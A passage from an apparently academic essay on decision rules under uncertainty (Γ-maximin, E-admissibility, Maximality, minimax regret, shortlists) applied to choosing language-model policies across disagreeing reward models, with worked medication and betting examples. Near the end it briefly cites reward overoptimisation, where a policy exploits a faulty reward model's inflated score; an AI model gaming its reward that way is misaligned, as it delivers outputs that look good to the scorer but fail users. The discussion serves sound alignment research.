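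Multiplying a model's scores by a positive constant, or subtracting a constant from them, doesn't change how that model ranks policies. It can change the Γ-maximin verdict, because the rule compares scores across models. X's lowest score, for instance, comes from model 1 and Y's from model 2. Troffaes assumes that payoffs are on the same utility scale in every state. Small bets for money come close to meeting that assumption, but learned rewards often don't.

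### The missing zero

*From Approximation to Emergence* proves that pairwise comparisons determine rewards only up to an additive constant c(x) for each prompt x. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that if several reward models have different constants, the minimum and median of their rewards are meaningless. The average still ranks the responses to a prompt correctly, because the constants shift it by the same amount for every response.

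For a whole policy, these constants average over the prompts to a single number per model, the mean of c(x). Therefore, no set of comparisons could reveal whether 2 had been subtracted from model 2's scores, but the subtraction reverses Γ-maximin's choice.

Taking the minimum for each output makes each model's constant on each prompt matter. If model 2's constant is far below model 1's on some prompt, model 2 scores every response to that prompt lower than model 1 does, so model 1 has no influence. The developer is then training on a single model for that prompt, and possibly on a different one for the next.

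Eisenstein and colleagues fix the zero during training by adding a small penalty for each compared pair, proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores. If the fitted gap for a pair is 3, the penalty pulls the scores towards 1.5 and −1.5, so that zero is halfway between the scores of the responses people compared. The penalty doesn't fix the unit, because scores of 15 and −15 also sum to zero. Models trained on labels for single outputs, such as whether a summary is factually accurate, have no free constant, so Eisenstein and colleagues combine them without adjustment.

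### The missing unit

The unit of a Bradley–Terry score measures how consistently people choose, which may differ from how much the choice matters. A gap of 1 means that people choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. If annotators always notice a spelling mistake but often miss a dangerous dose, a model can learn a larger gap for the spelling mistake. And if every comparison of some kind goes the same way, the fit keeps improving as the gap widens, so the size of the gap depends on when training stops.

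Some developers may not want to fix a unit for reward. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model used for optimisation only has to put responses in the right order, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. The right order is enough for picking the best of several sampled responses with one model, but not for comparing policies that randomise. For example, a response worth 0.6 is better than an even chance of a response worth 1 or one worth 0, which averages 0.5. Squaring every score keeps the responses in the same order but lowers 0.6 to 0.36, which makes the gamble better.

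Maximality's verdicts sometimes depend only on how each model ranks the policies. Suppose W contains every weighting and each policy always gives the same response to a single prompt. One policy then eliminates another exactly when every model gives it a higher score, so applying an increasing transformation to a model's scores doesn't change the verdict. E-admissibility also depends on the sizes of the scores. Given A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and K = (0.6, 0.6), it permits K, which is best under equal weights. If the developer squares the scores, K drops to (0.36, 0.36) and is no longer best under any weighting.

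### When rescaling affects the permissive rules

Adding a constant c to every policy's score under model i never changes which policies E-admissibility or Maximality permits. Each policy's expected value under a weighting w rises by the same amount, wᵢc, so every comparison between policies stays the same.

Multiplying model 2's scores by a positive number s has the same effect on comparisons as leaving the scores alone and replacing w₁ with

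w₁ / (w₁ + s·w₂).

When W contains every weighting, this replacement only rearranges the members of W, and the two rules permit the same policies. But the replacement can move a restricted W to a different range.

Suppose w₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. With the original scores, Y is better when w₁ is above 0.5 and X is better when it is below, so both rules permit both policies. Multiplying model 2's scores by 0.4 makes Y better whenever w₁ exceeds about 0.29, so both rules reject X. This rescaling is equivalent to keeping the original scores and letting w₁ range from 0.625 to about 0.79.

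A wider range of weights gives more protection against rescaling. If w₁ can range from 0.25 to 0.75, both policies survive rescaling by a factor of 0.4, though X would not survive a factor of 0.1. A rule such as "each model gets at least a quarter of the weight" therefore means little until the developer has settled the units.

### Blends of models as candidates

A developer with two reward models also has to decide whether blends of them count as candidates. Only E-admissibility depends on the answer.

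A blend never scores a policy below the lowest score the original models give it, so adding blends doesn't change Γ-maximin's scores. The same is true of the gap between two policies' scores, so Maximality's verdicts don't change either.

Including blends of the two models can change which options E-admissibility permits. K = (0.6, 0.6) ranks first only when w₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6, so E-admissibility permits K only if W contains such a weighting. With the two models alone, it permits only A and B. Γ-maximin picks K and Maximality permits all three options, with or without blends.

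Adding only the average of the two models makes K E-admissible, but this result depends on the models' scales. If the developer multiplies model 2's scores by 0.4, K is best only when w₁ is between about 0.21 and 0.375. The equal blend (w₁ = 0.5) falls outside that range, so K is no longer E-admissible.

Whether to include blends depends on what the weights represent. If they are degrees of belief about which model is right, leaving out blends means the developer must be certain of one model or the other, which is hard to defend. If the models express the settled values of two groups of people, a blend may be a view that nobody holds, and the developer has a better reason to exclude it.

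### Adding a candidate

Adding weightings to the set never rules out a policy that E-admissibility or Maximality already permits. E-admissibility permits a policy if some weighting ranks it first, and that weighting is still in the larger set. Maximality permits a policy if no alternative beats it under every weighting, and an alternative that fails this test in the smaller set also fails it in the larger one. However, adding a single carelessly chosen candidate may lead both rules to permit every policy.

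Γ-maximin can instead switch back and forth as models are added. Adding the third model in the table, which scores X at 1 and Y at 0, changes its choice from Y to X. Adding a fourth model that scores X at −1 and Y at 1 changes it back to Y, because the lowest scores are then −1 for X and 0 for Y.

Adding a candidate reward model cannot raise any policy's floor. Y's floor in the original example is 3, so Γ-maximin still chooses Y if the new model gives it at least 3. Duplicating a model also leaves the Γ-maximin choice unchanged, but it can change a choice based on average scores. X and Y both average 3.5, and a second copy of model 1 would make Y's average higher than X's.

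The choice of training data can decide the verdict. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when human preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the best-fitting reward model depends on how often each response appears in the comparisons. Suppose people choose response a over b, b over c, and c over a, each 75% of the time. If most comparisons involve b, the fitted model ranks a first, because a usually beats b. If most involve c, it ranks b first, because b usually beats c. Two developers who question the same people about the same three responses, but compare the pairs at different rates, could add different reward models to their candidate sets.

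### Reference policies and normalisation

Measuring every policy against a reference removes the arbitrary zero point of each candidate reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which plans for the worst case over reward functions that might express a designer's intentions, considers three references: the initial state, the average features in the training environment, and the expected reward across trajectories.

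The medication example showed that the choice of reference can decide the winner. Here, Γ-maximin picks whichever of X and Y is the reference. The unit of each model's scores also still matters. With a reference that scores (1, 1), Γ-maximin picks Y. Multiplying model 2's scores by 0.4 changes the gains to (1, 1.6) for X and (3, 0.8) for Y, and Γ-maximin then picks X.

Normalisation is meant to set the zero and the unit together. A simple version rescales each model so that the worst policy on the menu scores 0 and the best scores 1. But with only X and Y available, X becomes (0, 1) and Y becomes (1, 0), so they tie. The same happens with any two policies that the models rank in opposite orders, however lopsided the original scores.

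Adding a third policy breaks the tie, even if that policy is the worst one under both models:

| Third policy | X after normalising | Y after normalising | Γ-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (1, 0.6) | Y |
| (−6, 2) | (0.8, 1) | (1, 0.33) | X |

A developer can avoid this by normalising over a fixed collection of responses instead of the menu. This treats the spread of scores in that collection as equally important under every model. If the responses differ little in what one model measures, and so get almost equal scores from it, normalising inflates those small differences.

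### Minimax regret

Minimax regret, which picks the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best one available, is also unaffected by where each model's zero lies. Adding a constant to a model's scores raises every policy's score by the same amount, so the shortfalls don't change.

X scores 2 less than the best option under model 1, and Y scores 2 less than the best option under model 2, so they tie. Subtracting 2 from all of model 2's scores leaves the tie in place, but rescaling them breaks it. If the developer multiplies them by 0.4, Y's shortfall drops to 0.8 and Y wins. If the developer multiplies them by 1.5, Y's shortfall rises to 3 and X wins.

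Rescaling model 2's scores affects Γ-maximin and minimax regret in opposite ways here. Multiplying the scores by 0.4 lowers Y's worst score from 3 to 1.2, so Γ-maximin switches to X, which scores higher under model 2. It also shrinks the differences between policies under model 2, so that model has less influence on minimax regret. A developer who doesn't know the relative units therefore can't solve the problem by replacing one rule with the other.

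Bradley gives minimax regret credit for rejecting almost dominated options. In his coin example, a guaranteed penny was enough to make Γ-maximin choose the bet on ten heads in a row over the bet on a single head. The ten-toss bet's expected value can be about 69p lower than the one-toss bet's but never more than a penny higher, so minimax regret chooses the one-toss bet.

He also warns that the rule is computationally demanding. Its verdicts depend on which policies are available, including ones it rejects. Adding a policy that scores (0, 6) raises the best score under model 2 to 6, so Y's largest shortfall becomes 3 while X's stays at 2, and X wins. Adding (6, 0) instead makes Y win. The rule rejects the added policy in both cases.

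### Certainty equivalents

A third approach converts each model's verdict into a quantity that means the same under all of them. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, develop it for gambles over sums of money. The certainty equivalent of a gamble p under a utility function v is the sum c that is exactly as good as the gamble:

v(c) = E_p[v].

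Someone who is unsure which utility function to use can calculate a gamble's certainty equivalent under each function in a set and value the gamble at the lowest one. The certainty equivalent under a function v is the sure amount c for which v(c) equals the gamble's expected utility. Multiplying v by a positive number or adding a constant changes both sides of this equation in the same way, so c does not depend on v's zero or unit.

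A cautious person who finds any certainty equivalent from $3,500 to $4,500 plausible for a gamble with equal chances of $0 and $10,000 would pay at most $3,500 for it. A guaranteed $3,000 is worth $3,000 under every utility function, so caution never lowers the value of a certain amount.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use this to explain a familiar pattern in experiments. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. No single utility function fits both choices, because the second pair of gambles is the first pair with each probability divided by four. In their example, a set of two functions fits. Under one, the 80% gamble is worth about $2,904, less than the certain $3,000. The other gives the lower values for the 20% and 25% gambles, about $535 and $530. This supports the rule as a description of how people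 choose, but it doesn't show that a developer should adopt it.

The method also needs a scale like money, on which every utility function agrees that more is better. Reward models rarely come with one. A developer could build a substitute from two anchor responses, one that every model scores as bad and one that every model scores as good. The equivalent of a policy under model i is then the probability q of getting the good anchor instead of the bad one that makes the gamble as good as the policy:

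q = (vᵢ(π) − vᵢ(bad)) / (vᵢ(good) − vᵢ(bad)).

This rule is Γ-maximin on scores normalised so that the anchors score 0 and 1. Its equivalents are gambles, so it now applies caution to sure responses too.

The anchors can decide the outcome, just as a reference can. Suppose the bad anchor scores (0, 0). If the good anchor scores (5, 5), X becomes (0.4, 1) and Y becomes (0.8, 0.6), so Y wins. If the good anchor scores (5, 10), X becomes (0.4, 0.5) and Y becomes (0.8, 0.3), so X wins. Still, a developer can explain and defend a choice of anchors, unlike a constant left over from training.

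### Dropping unreliable candidates

An implausible candidate can still determine the worst case under any of these remedies. *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making* (Gärdenfors and Sahlin, 1982) proposes judging how reliable each probability function is, discarding those below a threshold, and applying Γ-maximin to the rest. Someone more willing to risk excluding the correct function sets a higher threshold.

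Suppose the three models in the table have reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 removes the third model, so Γ-maximin picks Y. A threshold of 0.2 keeps it, so Γ-maximin picks X. The developer has replaced an arbitrary list of models with an arbitrary threshold, although the threshold makes explicit how reliable a model must be to be included.

A method called Alpha Cut bases reliability on fit to the evidence. It discards any probability function that gave the evidence less than α times the highest probability given by any function in the set. In *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) examine the method with a coin of unknown bias, starting from a set that puts the probability of heads between 0.01 and 0.99. With α = 0.75, a single toss that lands heads raises the lower limit to about 0.74, which rules out a fair coin. After 293 heads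 in a row, the lower limit is still only about 0.75.

They also find that Alpha Cut can lead to a sure loss. After three heads and one tail, the method puts the lowest probability of heads at about 0.74 and that of tails at about 0.72. Someone using Γ-maximin would therefore pay 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 on heads and 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 on tails, spending 1.20 for a certain return of 1. This happens because the method cuts the candidate set separately for each bet. A developer can avoid this loss by cutting the set once and using the result for every decision.

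A cutoff based on fit becomes very strict as data accumulate. If one reward model gives each choice people made a probability of 0.70 and another gives each 0.69, the second model's likelihood is about 24% of the first's after 100 comparisons, but less than a millionth after 1,000. Almost any threshold would then remove the second model, even though it predicts each choice almost as well as the first.

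Fit to existing comparisons may also be a poor guide to reliability. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes, using five versions of the underlying language model that differed only in their random seed for pretraining. The standard deviation of accuracy on familiar data was at most 1.2 percentage points. But on the summarisation and dialogue tasks, two reward models built on different versions disagreed more than half the time about the best of the same 16 responses. A threshold on accuracy would have kept nearly all of these models or separated them by differences too small to mean much, and it could not have shown which to trust on new responses.

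## How many options remain and how to pick one

If a developer keeps every candidate reward model because they cannot tell which to trust, one uninformative candidate can stop E-admissibility and Maximality from rejecting any policy. Even a sensible candidate set may leave many policies permitted. In either case, the developer needs another way to choose one.

### Candidates that block every rejection

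Suppose training goes wrong and one reward model gives every policy the same score. If W contains the weighting that puts all the weight on this model, every policy ties for first under that weighting, so E-admissibility permits the whole menu. The strict version of Maximality does too, because no alternative is better under that weighting. The weak version can still reject policies, because it lets an alternative rule out a policy despite tying with it under some weightings. Γ-maximin also permits everything if the constant score is below the lowest value each policy would otherwise have, since all the policies then have the same lowest value.

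Capping the constant model's weight at, say, 90% removes the problem. The constant model then only shrinks the gaps between policies, and the other models determine the result of every comparison.

A reward model R and its negative, −R, cause similar trouble. Suppose three policies score 3, 2 and 0 under R, and so −3, −2 and 0 under −R. Maximality permits all three, because whenever R ranks one policy above another, −R ranks it below. If R and −R are the only candidates, E-admissibility permits the policies that score 3 and 0 under R, because each is best under one of the models. If blends of the two also count as candidates, E-admissibility permits all three policies, because the equal blend gives each a score of 0.

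Γ-maximin does choose a policy here, but for a poor reason, because its choice depends on where R's zero is set. The three policies' lowest scores are −3, −2 and 0, so it picks the third. If the developer had subtracted 2 from R before taking its negative, the lowest scores would have been −1, 0 and −2, and it would have picked the second.

Few developers would include an exact negative, but someone who claims to have no idea whether longer answers are better or worse has a candidate set much like this one. Capping the weight on −R also helps here. If −R can have at most 40% of the weight, every blend is a positive multiple of R, so all three rules follow R's ranking.

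### Options that are almost dominated

Bradley's coin bets show a milder version of the problem. If the coin could have any bias, Maximality permits a bet that pays a guaranteed penny on top of the winnings for ten heads in a row, even though this bet is better than the bet on a single head only if the chance of heads is below about 1% or above about 99.9%. Bradley calls the rule "perhaps, too permissive".

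Nine out of ten reward models might score policy A a full point higher than policy B, while the tenth scores B higher by 0.001. If W contains every weighting, both policies remain. B has the higher weighted score only when the tenth model gets more than 99.9% of the weight, so even a loose cap on each model's weight would eliminate B. In the coin example, ruling out biases below 2% and above 98% is enough to reject the ten-toss bet.

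### How many policies survive

The size of the permitted set depends on how much the models agree. Suppose each model gives 1,000 policies independent random scores without ties, and W contains every weighting. Maximality then rejects a policy only if some other policy scores higher under every model.

With two models, list the policies from highest to lowest by their score under model 1. The policy in place i survives only if it has the highest model 2 score among the top i, which has probability 1/i. The expected number of survivors is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5. Extending the calculation gives about 157 survivors with five models and about 765 with ten. Reward models trained on similar data should agree far more than random scores do, so a developer can expect fewer survivors than this.

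Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty*, report the number of maximal options in two worked examples. In one, an investor chooses among ten stocks whose payoffs depend on which of five economic scenarios occurs. The investor can give only a range for the probability of each scenario, such as 20% to 40%. Six of the ten stocks are maximal. They adapted this example from one by Jansen and colleagues so that more than three stocks would be maximal, so six is not a typical figure.

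The other example concerns a classifier that predicts whether each of three labels applies to an item and loses one point for each mistake. The probabilities that the labels apply lie between 0.4 and 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6, and 0.1 and 0.7, respectively. Maximality permits all eight possible predictions. E-admissibility would also permit all eight, because each range includes values on both sides of 0.5, so either answer can be best for each label and any combination of answers can be best overall. With ten such labels, all 1,024 predictions would be permitted. Each label whose range lies entirely on one side of 0.5 halves the number of permitted predictions.

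Permitted sets can also grow with the number of steps a system takes. *Multi-objective dynamic programming with limited precision* (2020) studies planning with several objectives, where each policy has one total per objective. A list of totals is nondominated if no other list is at least as good on every objective and better on one. With q objectives, d steps and whole-number rewards from 0 to R at each step, there are at most

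(R·d + 1)^(q − 1)

nondominated lists. Each of the first q − 1 totals can take R·d + 1 values, and for each combination of these only the highest final total survives. With two objectives, 20 steps and rewards of 0 or 1, this allows at most 21 nondominated lists, even if two choices at each step give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, policies.

The limit no longer holds if rewards can be fractions. Suppose the policy chooses at each step which of two objectives receives a reward, and the reward halves each time. Every policy has a different pair of totals, but all the pairs have the same sum, so none dominates another and all 1,048,576 remain. If the process has no fixed end and policies can change their behaviour over time, the number of nondominated lists can be infinite.

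A large permitted set also takes longer to compute. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) gives a method for finding all the potentially optimal policies, which are the E-admissible ones. The running time of an earlier algorithm depends mainly on the number of these policies. Oh and Kim's method avoids linear programs, and its running time grows in proportion to that number.

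### The dispute over permissiveness

Writers on rationality and effective altruism forums disagree about whether Maximality permits nearly everything. One critic gives the example of choosing whether to support a pause in AI development, oppose it or do nothing, when the probability that a pause reduces existential risk is between 0.45 and 0.65. If a helpful pause does as much good as a harmful one does damage, supporting it is the best option at 0.65 and the worst at 0.45, so Maximality permits all three options.

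The critic compares this to motivated reasoning, because an option survives if its defender can find one plausible probability that favours it, regardless of the rest of the range. The critic also objects that the rule uses only the ends of the range and discards anything else the range was meant to convey.

Maximality depends only on the ends of a range, but narrowing the range can still change its verdicts. Suppose a helpful pause gains 1 and a harmful one loses 0.5. If the probability that the pause is helpful lies between 0.45 and 0.65, supporting it has an expected value of at least 0.175, so Maximality rejects doing nothing. With a range from 0.1 to 0.9, it would not. Another contributor accepts that comparing options under every hypothesis leaves almost all of them unranked, but argues that limiting the weights can produce a much stronger ranking.

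Defenders can also question whether permissiveness is a fault. According to *how to not do decision theory backwards*, an essay on one of these forums, an intuition that someone should choose A is only a claim that there are decisive reasons to choose A, not a further reason to choose it. If so, the feeling that a rule should reject more options does not count against the rule. If the reasons for two policies do not settle which is better, a rule is right to permit both, though a developer still has to deploy one of them.

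### Picking strategies

In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) examine what the rules imply about this final step. They define a picking strategy as a function that selects one option from each menu a person might face. A strategy follows a rule if it never picks an option that the rule rejects.

Pettigrew and colleagues then treat the strategies themselves as options. The person does not know which menu will come up, and a strategy's payoff is the payoff of the option it picks from that menu. Applying a rule to this choice among strategies shows whether the rule permits the strategies that follow it. A rule that rejects all of them undermines itself, and Pettigrew and colleagues argue that no rule that fails this test can be correct. Passing the test proves little, since a rule that permits everything also passes.

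Maximising expected value under a single probability function passes if the menu gives no information about the state. Picking the best option from every menu also gives the best average over menus.

Γ-maximin can fail, as a version of Ellsberg's experiment shows. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A person will face either a choice between bets 1E and 1F or a choice between bets 2E and 2F, with payoffs in pounds:

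| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1E | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 1F | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2E | 11 | 1 | 11 | 4.33 |
| 2F | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

Γ-maximin picks 1E and 2F. If the two choices are equally likely to be offered, this strategy pays an average of 5 whichever colour comes up. On red, for instance, it pays 10 in one choice and 0 in the other. The reverse strategy, 1F and 2E, pays an average of 6 on every colour. Γ-maximin therefore rejects 1E and 2F when it ranks whole strategies, even though that is the only strategy that matches its picks in the individual choices.

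The medication example can produce the same result. Suppose the developer will supply one of two services. One cannot refer users to a doctor, so its menu contains only A and C. The other cannot give full details, so its menu contains only B and C. Γ-maximin picks C from both menus, because C's floor of 0.4 beats the 0.25 of A and of B. If the services are equally likely, the four strategies have these average rewards:

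| Pick without referrals | Pick without full details | Model 1 | Model 2 | Values of w₁ that support both picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| A | C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 to 0.75 |
| C | B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.25 to 0.4 |
| C | C | 0.4 | 0.4 | None |

Picking C both times earns 0.4 under either model, while picking A and B earns 0.5.

Pettigrew and colleagues reject the defence that Γ-maximin applies only to ordinary choices and not to choices among strategies. They argue that proponents offer these rules for decisions of every kind, and that any choice among strategies has the same structure as some ordinary choice among bets. A better defence is that the conflict depends on the odds. If the chance of the service without referrals is below 30% or above 70%, Γ-maximin permits picking C both times. Pettigrew and colleagues give a more general result, but it assumes precise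 probabilities over a broad range of menus.

### One weighting for every menu

E-admissibility permits both options on each of the two medication menus, so all four strategies follow it. To apply it to the strategies, the developer needs a set of joint probability functions over reward models and menus. Pettigrew and colleagues give their sharpest result for complete independence, where every function in the set treats the menu as irrelevant to which model is right. Each function then combines a weighting w with a probability μ(M) for each menu M. The value of a strategy s is

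Σ μ(M) · V(s(M), w), summed over the menus M.

This sum reaches its maximum only if every pick that has some chance of being needed is best under w. E-admissibility therefore permits a strategy exactly when a single weighting makes all those picks best. Picking C from both menus fails because one pick requires w₁ to be at most 0.4 and the other requires it to be at least 0.6. In the Ellsberg case, picking both 1E and 2F fails for the same reason, since 1E requires the probability of black to be at most 7/30 and 2F requires it to be at least 13/30.

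E-admissibility does not undermine itself as Γ-maximin does, because it permits some of the strategies that follow it. Every option it permits on a menu belongs to some permitted strategy, but one weighting must support a person's picks across all menus. If the menu does carry information about the state, the same condition applies after updating, so one joint probability function must support all the picks.

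Maximality requires this consistency less often, because it rejects a strategy only if one alternative is better under every joint probability function. When the two services are equally likely, picking A and B beats picking C twice under both models, so Maximality rejects picking C twice. Suppose instead that the service without referrals has a 90% chance. Picking A and B is then worth only 0.3 when w₁ is 0.25, so Maximality keeps the strategy of picking C twice, which E-admissibility still rejects. Maximality also keeps that strategy if the developer can say only that the chance is between 10% and 90%.

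Pettigrew and colleagues prove that Maximality permits only strategies that follow a single probability function if two conditions hold. The person must have precise probabilities for which menu will come up, and the chance of a menu with a tie for best must be zero under every probability function. A bet that pays £1 meets the second condition if its price could be anything from £0 to £1 and no exact price has a positive probability, because each probability function makes the person indifferent at exactly one price.

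The proof relies on Abraham Wald's theorem that, under these conditions, any strategy that is best under no probability function does worse in every state than some strategy that is best under one. The range of possible menus therefore plays the same role as mixed policies did when they made E-admissibility and Maximality agree on a single menu.

### Picking at random

Choosing at random among permitted options can earn less than choosing consistently, though it may seem fair. In the medication example, choosing with equal probability from each menu earns an average of 0.45 under both models, which is less than the 0.5 from always picking A and B where they are available.

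Picking at random is a problem in general because it sometimes selects an option that a given weighting ranks below another. If this can happen under every weighting in W, each weighting ranks a consistent strategy above the random one, so E-admissibility rules out the random strategy. Maximality also rules it out under the conditions above. Pettigrew and colleagues add that uncertainty about which permitted option one will pick has the same effect, if precise probabilities describe that uncertainty.

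Pettigrew (2025), in *Lecture 4*, illustrates the loss with a bet on a tennis match. The bet pays £10 if a player wins, its price is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £10, and her probability of winning lies in some range. Suppose the range is 0.25 to 0.75. Both permissive rules then allow either buying or declining the bet at prices from £2.50 to £7.50. Someone who decides by tossing a fair coin at those prices ends up, on average, about 31p per offer worse off than someone who always acts on a probability of 0.5, whether or not the player wins.

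This does not rule out the mixed policy D, because A and B tie for first place at w₁ = 0.5 when both are on the menu. Random picking fails across many menus because no single weighting makes all the permitted options tie on every menu.

A defender might say that nobody has precise probabilities for which option they will pick. Pettigrew and colleagues represent someone like this with a set of strategies. A natural extension of E-admissibility still rejects the set unless one weighting supports all its members, since each weighting favours its own strategy. Maximality can permit the set because different weightings favour different replacements. But it is unclear how anyone would carry out such a plan, except by tossing a coin of unknown bias.

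They also consider judging a rule by the best option it permits. This would remove the objection to random picking, but it would also make a rule that permits everything the best one.

### What remains of the difference from averaging

A developer who accepts these results would choose one weighting from W and use it for every service. This amounts to training on one blended reward function. Averaging the models' scores is the special case with equal weights.

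Keeping to one weighting makes the developer's choices consistent but removes much of the protection that motivated using a set of models. In the earlier example of a faulty model, four models correctly score an output at 0.2 and the fifth scores it at 5. If the fifth model gets more than a sixth of the weight, this output ranks above one worth 1. The system is therefore still open to the overoptimisation that made averaging unsafe.

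Pettigrew and colleagues reply on behalf of people who think some options are incomparable. Such a person picks as if they had a single probability function, but this doesn't mean they have one. Suppose a developer improves A slightly, so that it scores 1.01 under model 1 and 0.01 under model 2. Anyone who believed in equal weights would now judge A better than B. A developer who has only suspended judgement would still find neither better, because B still scores higher overall when w₁ is 0.25. On this view, coordinating choices across menus gives a reason to reject some strategies, but not to reject A or B individually.

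The reply explains how the developer's judgements differ from those of someone who averages, but a developer who has committed to equal weights will pick the improved A too. Pettigrew and colleagues leave open how far the resulting position is from permissivism, the view that the same evidence can allow several precise probability functions, any of which a person may adopt. In his lecture, Pettigrew says that choosing a strategy and keeping to it amounts to a version of permissivism.

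Pettigrew and colleagues acknowledge that someone might see no value in coordination, because the person in their examples faces only one of the menus. (Seidenfeld's example, by contrast, involves choices made in sequence.) This objection is weaker for a deployed system that serves many users. If half of them use each medication service, picking C for everyone loses an average of 0.1 per answer under both models. But a developer who regards each bad medical answer as a separate failure will not find this comparison of averages persuasive.

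Someone who wants both consistency and caution can apply Γ-maximin once, to whole strategies. When the services are equally likely, it selects A and B. This strategy guarantees an average of 0.5 and is the best one for any w₁ from 0.4 to 0.6. Like the whole-policy floor in training, the guarantee covers only the average.

### Shortlists of a fixed length

A developer may not need a single policy immediately if a person can review a few candidates. Nakharutai and colleagues propose budgeted rules, which return at most k options. They measure regret as the most a person could expect to gain, under any weighting in W, by exchanging a returned option for an omitted one.

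The regret of a shortlist S can be defined in two ways. In the minimax version, the person commits to an option in S, and an opponent then picks the most damaging alternative outside S. In the maximin version, the opponent picks the alternative first, and the person answers with the best option in S. The maximin regret is never larger than the minimax regret, because the person can answer different alternatives with different options. In either version, the rule selects a shortlist of size k with the smallest regret. If that regret is negative, the shortlist contains every maximal option, and the rule returns only those.

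When k is 1, both versions reduce to minimax regret, which *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* applies to a feasible set of reward functions. In the medication example, the best single choice is C, with a regret of 0.35, compared with 0.5 for A and B. The best pair is A and B, because the most anyone could gain by swapping one of them for C is 0.15. Building a shortlist one option at a time can therefore miss the best shortlist.

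Nakharutai and colleagues tested the rules on 500 random problems, each with 20 options, five states and a set of 20 probability functions. They constructed the problems so that exactly six options were maximal. With k = 6, the maximin shortlist contained only maximal options in every problem, while the minimax shortlist did so in 44%. With k = 2, the figures were 99.2% for maximin and 100% for minimax. They prefer the maximin version when its computing time is manageable. That time can grow very quickly with the size of the shortlist, whereas the minimax version needs only pairwise comparisons and some sorting.

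The two versions can also produce different kinds of shortlist. In the classification example, the two predictions in the best minimax pair disagree about all three labels. Those in the best maximin pair differ only on the third label, which has the widest range of probabilities. A simpler method would score each option separately and keep the top k, but Nakharutai and colleagues warn that it might select several near-duplicates.

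A budget limits how many options a person has to consider, but it does not make their choices consistent across menus. With k = 1, the rule picks A over C and B over C in pairwise choices, but picks C when all three policies are available, even though no weighting in W supports choosing C there. The shortlists also depend on the units of each reward model, as all comparisons of regret do.

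## Choices in sequence and the value of new information

Developers usually make a series of decisions and learn things between them, which leads to problems that don't show up in a single choice. Γ-maximin can lead a developer to turn down free information. E-admissibility and Maximality can permit one series of choices when another is better under every weighting.

### Paying to avoid information

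Seidenfeld's sequential example carries over to the medication policies. A fair coin decides whether D follows A or B for the whole deployment. A supplier offers the developer a choice between C and D, at a price in the same units as reward:

- For 0.40, the developer chooses before seeing the coin.
- For 0.35, the developer sees the coin and then chooses.

If the developer pays 0.40, Γ-maximin picks D, which is worth 0.5 under both models, for a net gain of 0.10. If the developer pays 0.35 and the coin lands heads, D becomes A, whose lowest value is 0.25, so Γ-maximin picks C. If it lands tails, D becomes B, and Γ-maximin again picks C. Either way, the developer gains 0.05. A developer who foresees this will pay 0.40, and so turn down information that comes with a discount of 0.05.

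The developer would do better to give up 0.35, look at the coin and deploy whichever policy it selected. Judged in advance, that plan gains 0.15 under both models. But the developer cannot count on carrying it out, because Γ-maximin ranks C above the selected policy once the coin has fallen.

The same thing can happen without a supplier. Suppose a random draw has already assigned a service to A or B, and a log records the result. A developer who approves the launch without opening the log has a floor of 0.5. A developer who opens it will replace whichever policy was drawn with C, for a floor of 0.4. Γ-maximin therefore favours leaving the log closed, even if doing so lowers the floor by almost 0.1. This is the earlier difference between the worst case of a policy and the worst case of each output, but here the developer moves from the first to the second by reading the log.

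### When free information helps

Someone with a single probability function never expects to lose by looking at free information, a result due to the statistician I. J. Good. They can always ignore what they learn, and sometimes it lets them make a better choice. For a developer with weight w₁ on model 1, seeing the coin before choosing is worth

½ max(w₁, 0.4) + ½ max(1 − w₁, 0.4),

compared with 0.5 for choosing D without looking. At w₁ = 0.5 the two are equal. At w₁ = 0.75 the developer keeps A after heads but switches to C after tails, which raises the average to 0.575.

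This explains why E-admissibility can allow the developer to take the information. Under every weighting in W, giving up 0.35 to look is better than giving up 0.40 for D, by between 0.05 and 0.125, provided the developer uses the same weighting for the later choice. If the developer compares complete plans, E-admissibility and Maximality both rule out giving up 0.40 for D, because looking and then deploying the selected policy earns 0.05 more under both models.

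The advantage is less certain if the developer chooses again after the toss. E-admissibility then permits both C and the selected policy, and a developer who expects to pick C has a reason not to look. Levi's two-tier rule always gives the developer this reason if security means the lowest expected value, because it picks C whenever the only alternative is A or B.

In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2015) examine the conflict between imprecise beliefs and the idea that nobody should pay to avoid free evidence. They show that Good's theorem does not generalise to imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing decision rules. They prefer rules that permit agents to avoid free evidence over rules that require them to avoid it. By that standard, E-admissibility does better than Γ-maximin, though adding a security tier removes the advantage.

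### The failure of independence

Γ-maximin turns down the information because it violates full independence. It ranks C above A and also above B. Under independence, these two rankings would settle how C compares with D:

1. C is better than A, so C is better than an equal mixture of A and C.
2. C is better than B, so an equal mixture of A and C is better than an equal mixture of A and B, which is D.

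It would follow that C is better than D. Under Γ-maximin, the first step holds because C's floor is 0.4 and the mixture's is 0.325, but the second fails because D's floor is 0.5. The hedge that Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms favor lasts only until the coin lands, so an agent who prefers D before the toss prefers C afterwards.

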